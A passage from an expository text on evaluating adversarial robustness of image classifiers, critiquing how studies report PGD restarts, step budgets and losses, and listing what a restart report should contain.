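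The random noise also complicates restarts, because the classifier will eventually reject even an unaltered image by chance if an evaluator tests the image often enough. Addepalli and colleagues therefore used a fixed set of noise samples for each attack, so that extra runs could not lower accuracy merely by giving the classifier more chances to fail.

#### Restarts as support for a comparison

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* reports that attack success rose with three random starts per image, so it does not claim a plateau. It relies instead on the comparison between standard and differential attention, whose result stayed the same. In differential attention, a transformer subtracts one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant information.

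Part of the rise may come from how the paper combines the runs. Its main results average success over several runs, so an image attacked successfully in only one of three runs counts as a third of a success. In the restart test, the same image would normally count as a full success.

Running PGD from three starts makes it less likely that an unlucky start decided the comparison, but it helps less if PGD misses more adversarial examples on one design than on the other. In Addepalli and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, AWP was ahead of FLSS by 2.1 points after ten PGD runs, but behind by 0.4 points under the six attacks. The differential-attention study also used AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which are a better check on its comparison than two more PGD starts.

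#### A plateau at one radius

Durgule attacked small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and found that the average loss levelled off before the last of 20 steps. Durgule took this as a sign that 20 steps were enough to approximate convergence. But Croce and Hein had already found that the loss from PGD with a fixed step size can level off below what better step sizes reach.

In one comparison, the study used two adversarially trained networks, one trained with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. Their average losses at the end of the attack were 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Taken at face value, this means that PGD's final loss is almost useless for judging robustness.

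However, Durgule measured the losses at ε = 0.1 and those accuracies at ε = 0.2. An attack limited to 0.1 cannot find adversarial examples that need a change of 0.15, so the losses don't reflect them. At ε = 0.1, the two networks had similar accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%) as well as similar losses.

The losses at ε = 0.2 must have been higher on the weaker network. PGD fooled it on about 90% of the images it originally classified correctly, and each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69. For the strongest attacks, the average loss over all the originally correct images was therefore at least 0.63, well above both averages that Durgule compares.

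The study also averages over 3,000 images, with one recorded run each, so it can't show whether many runs on the same image would agree. For its accuracy figures, it uses three restarts per image and keeps the worst result, but only to strengthen the attack.

### What a report of restarts should contain

The same set of runs can support different conclusions depending on how a researcher combines and describes them. A useful report would include:

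- **The number of runs.** The researcher should also state whether an image counts as broken after any success, or whether the figure comes from an average or from the run with the highest loss.
- **The step budget.** This means the number of steps and their size, together with the norm and radius of the allowed set.
- **The loss.** If the attack maximizes one loss but the researcher chooses between runs by another, the report needs both.
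- **The spread for each input.** The lowest and highest final losses would show whether the runs agree, and the number of successful runs would show how much depended on the starting point.
- **An independent attack on the same inputs.** It should use a different objective or search method, and the report should give the number of images that survived every restart but fell to this attack.

The spread also gives a forecast of how many new images another run would break. Suppose 40 images were each broken by exactly one of ten runs. On average, each run broke four images that no other run broke, so an eleventh run should break about four new images at most. This is the Good–Turing estimate again, applied to images instead of maxima. It predicts only what another run of the same attack would find, so a forecast near zero is a reason to stop adding restarts and try a different attack.
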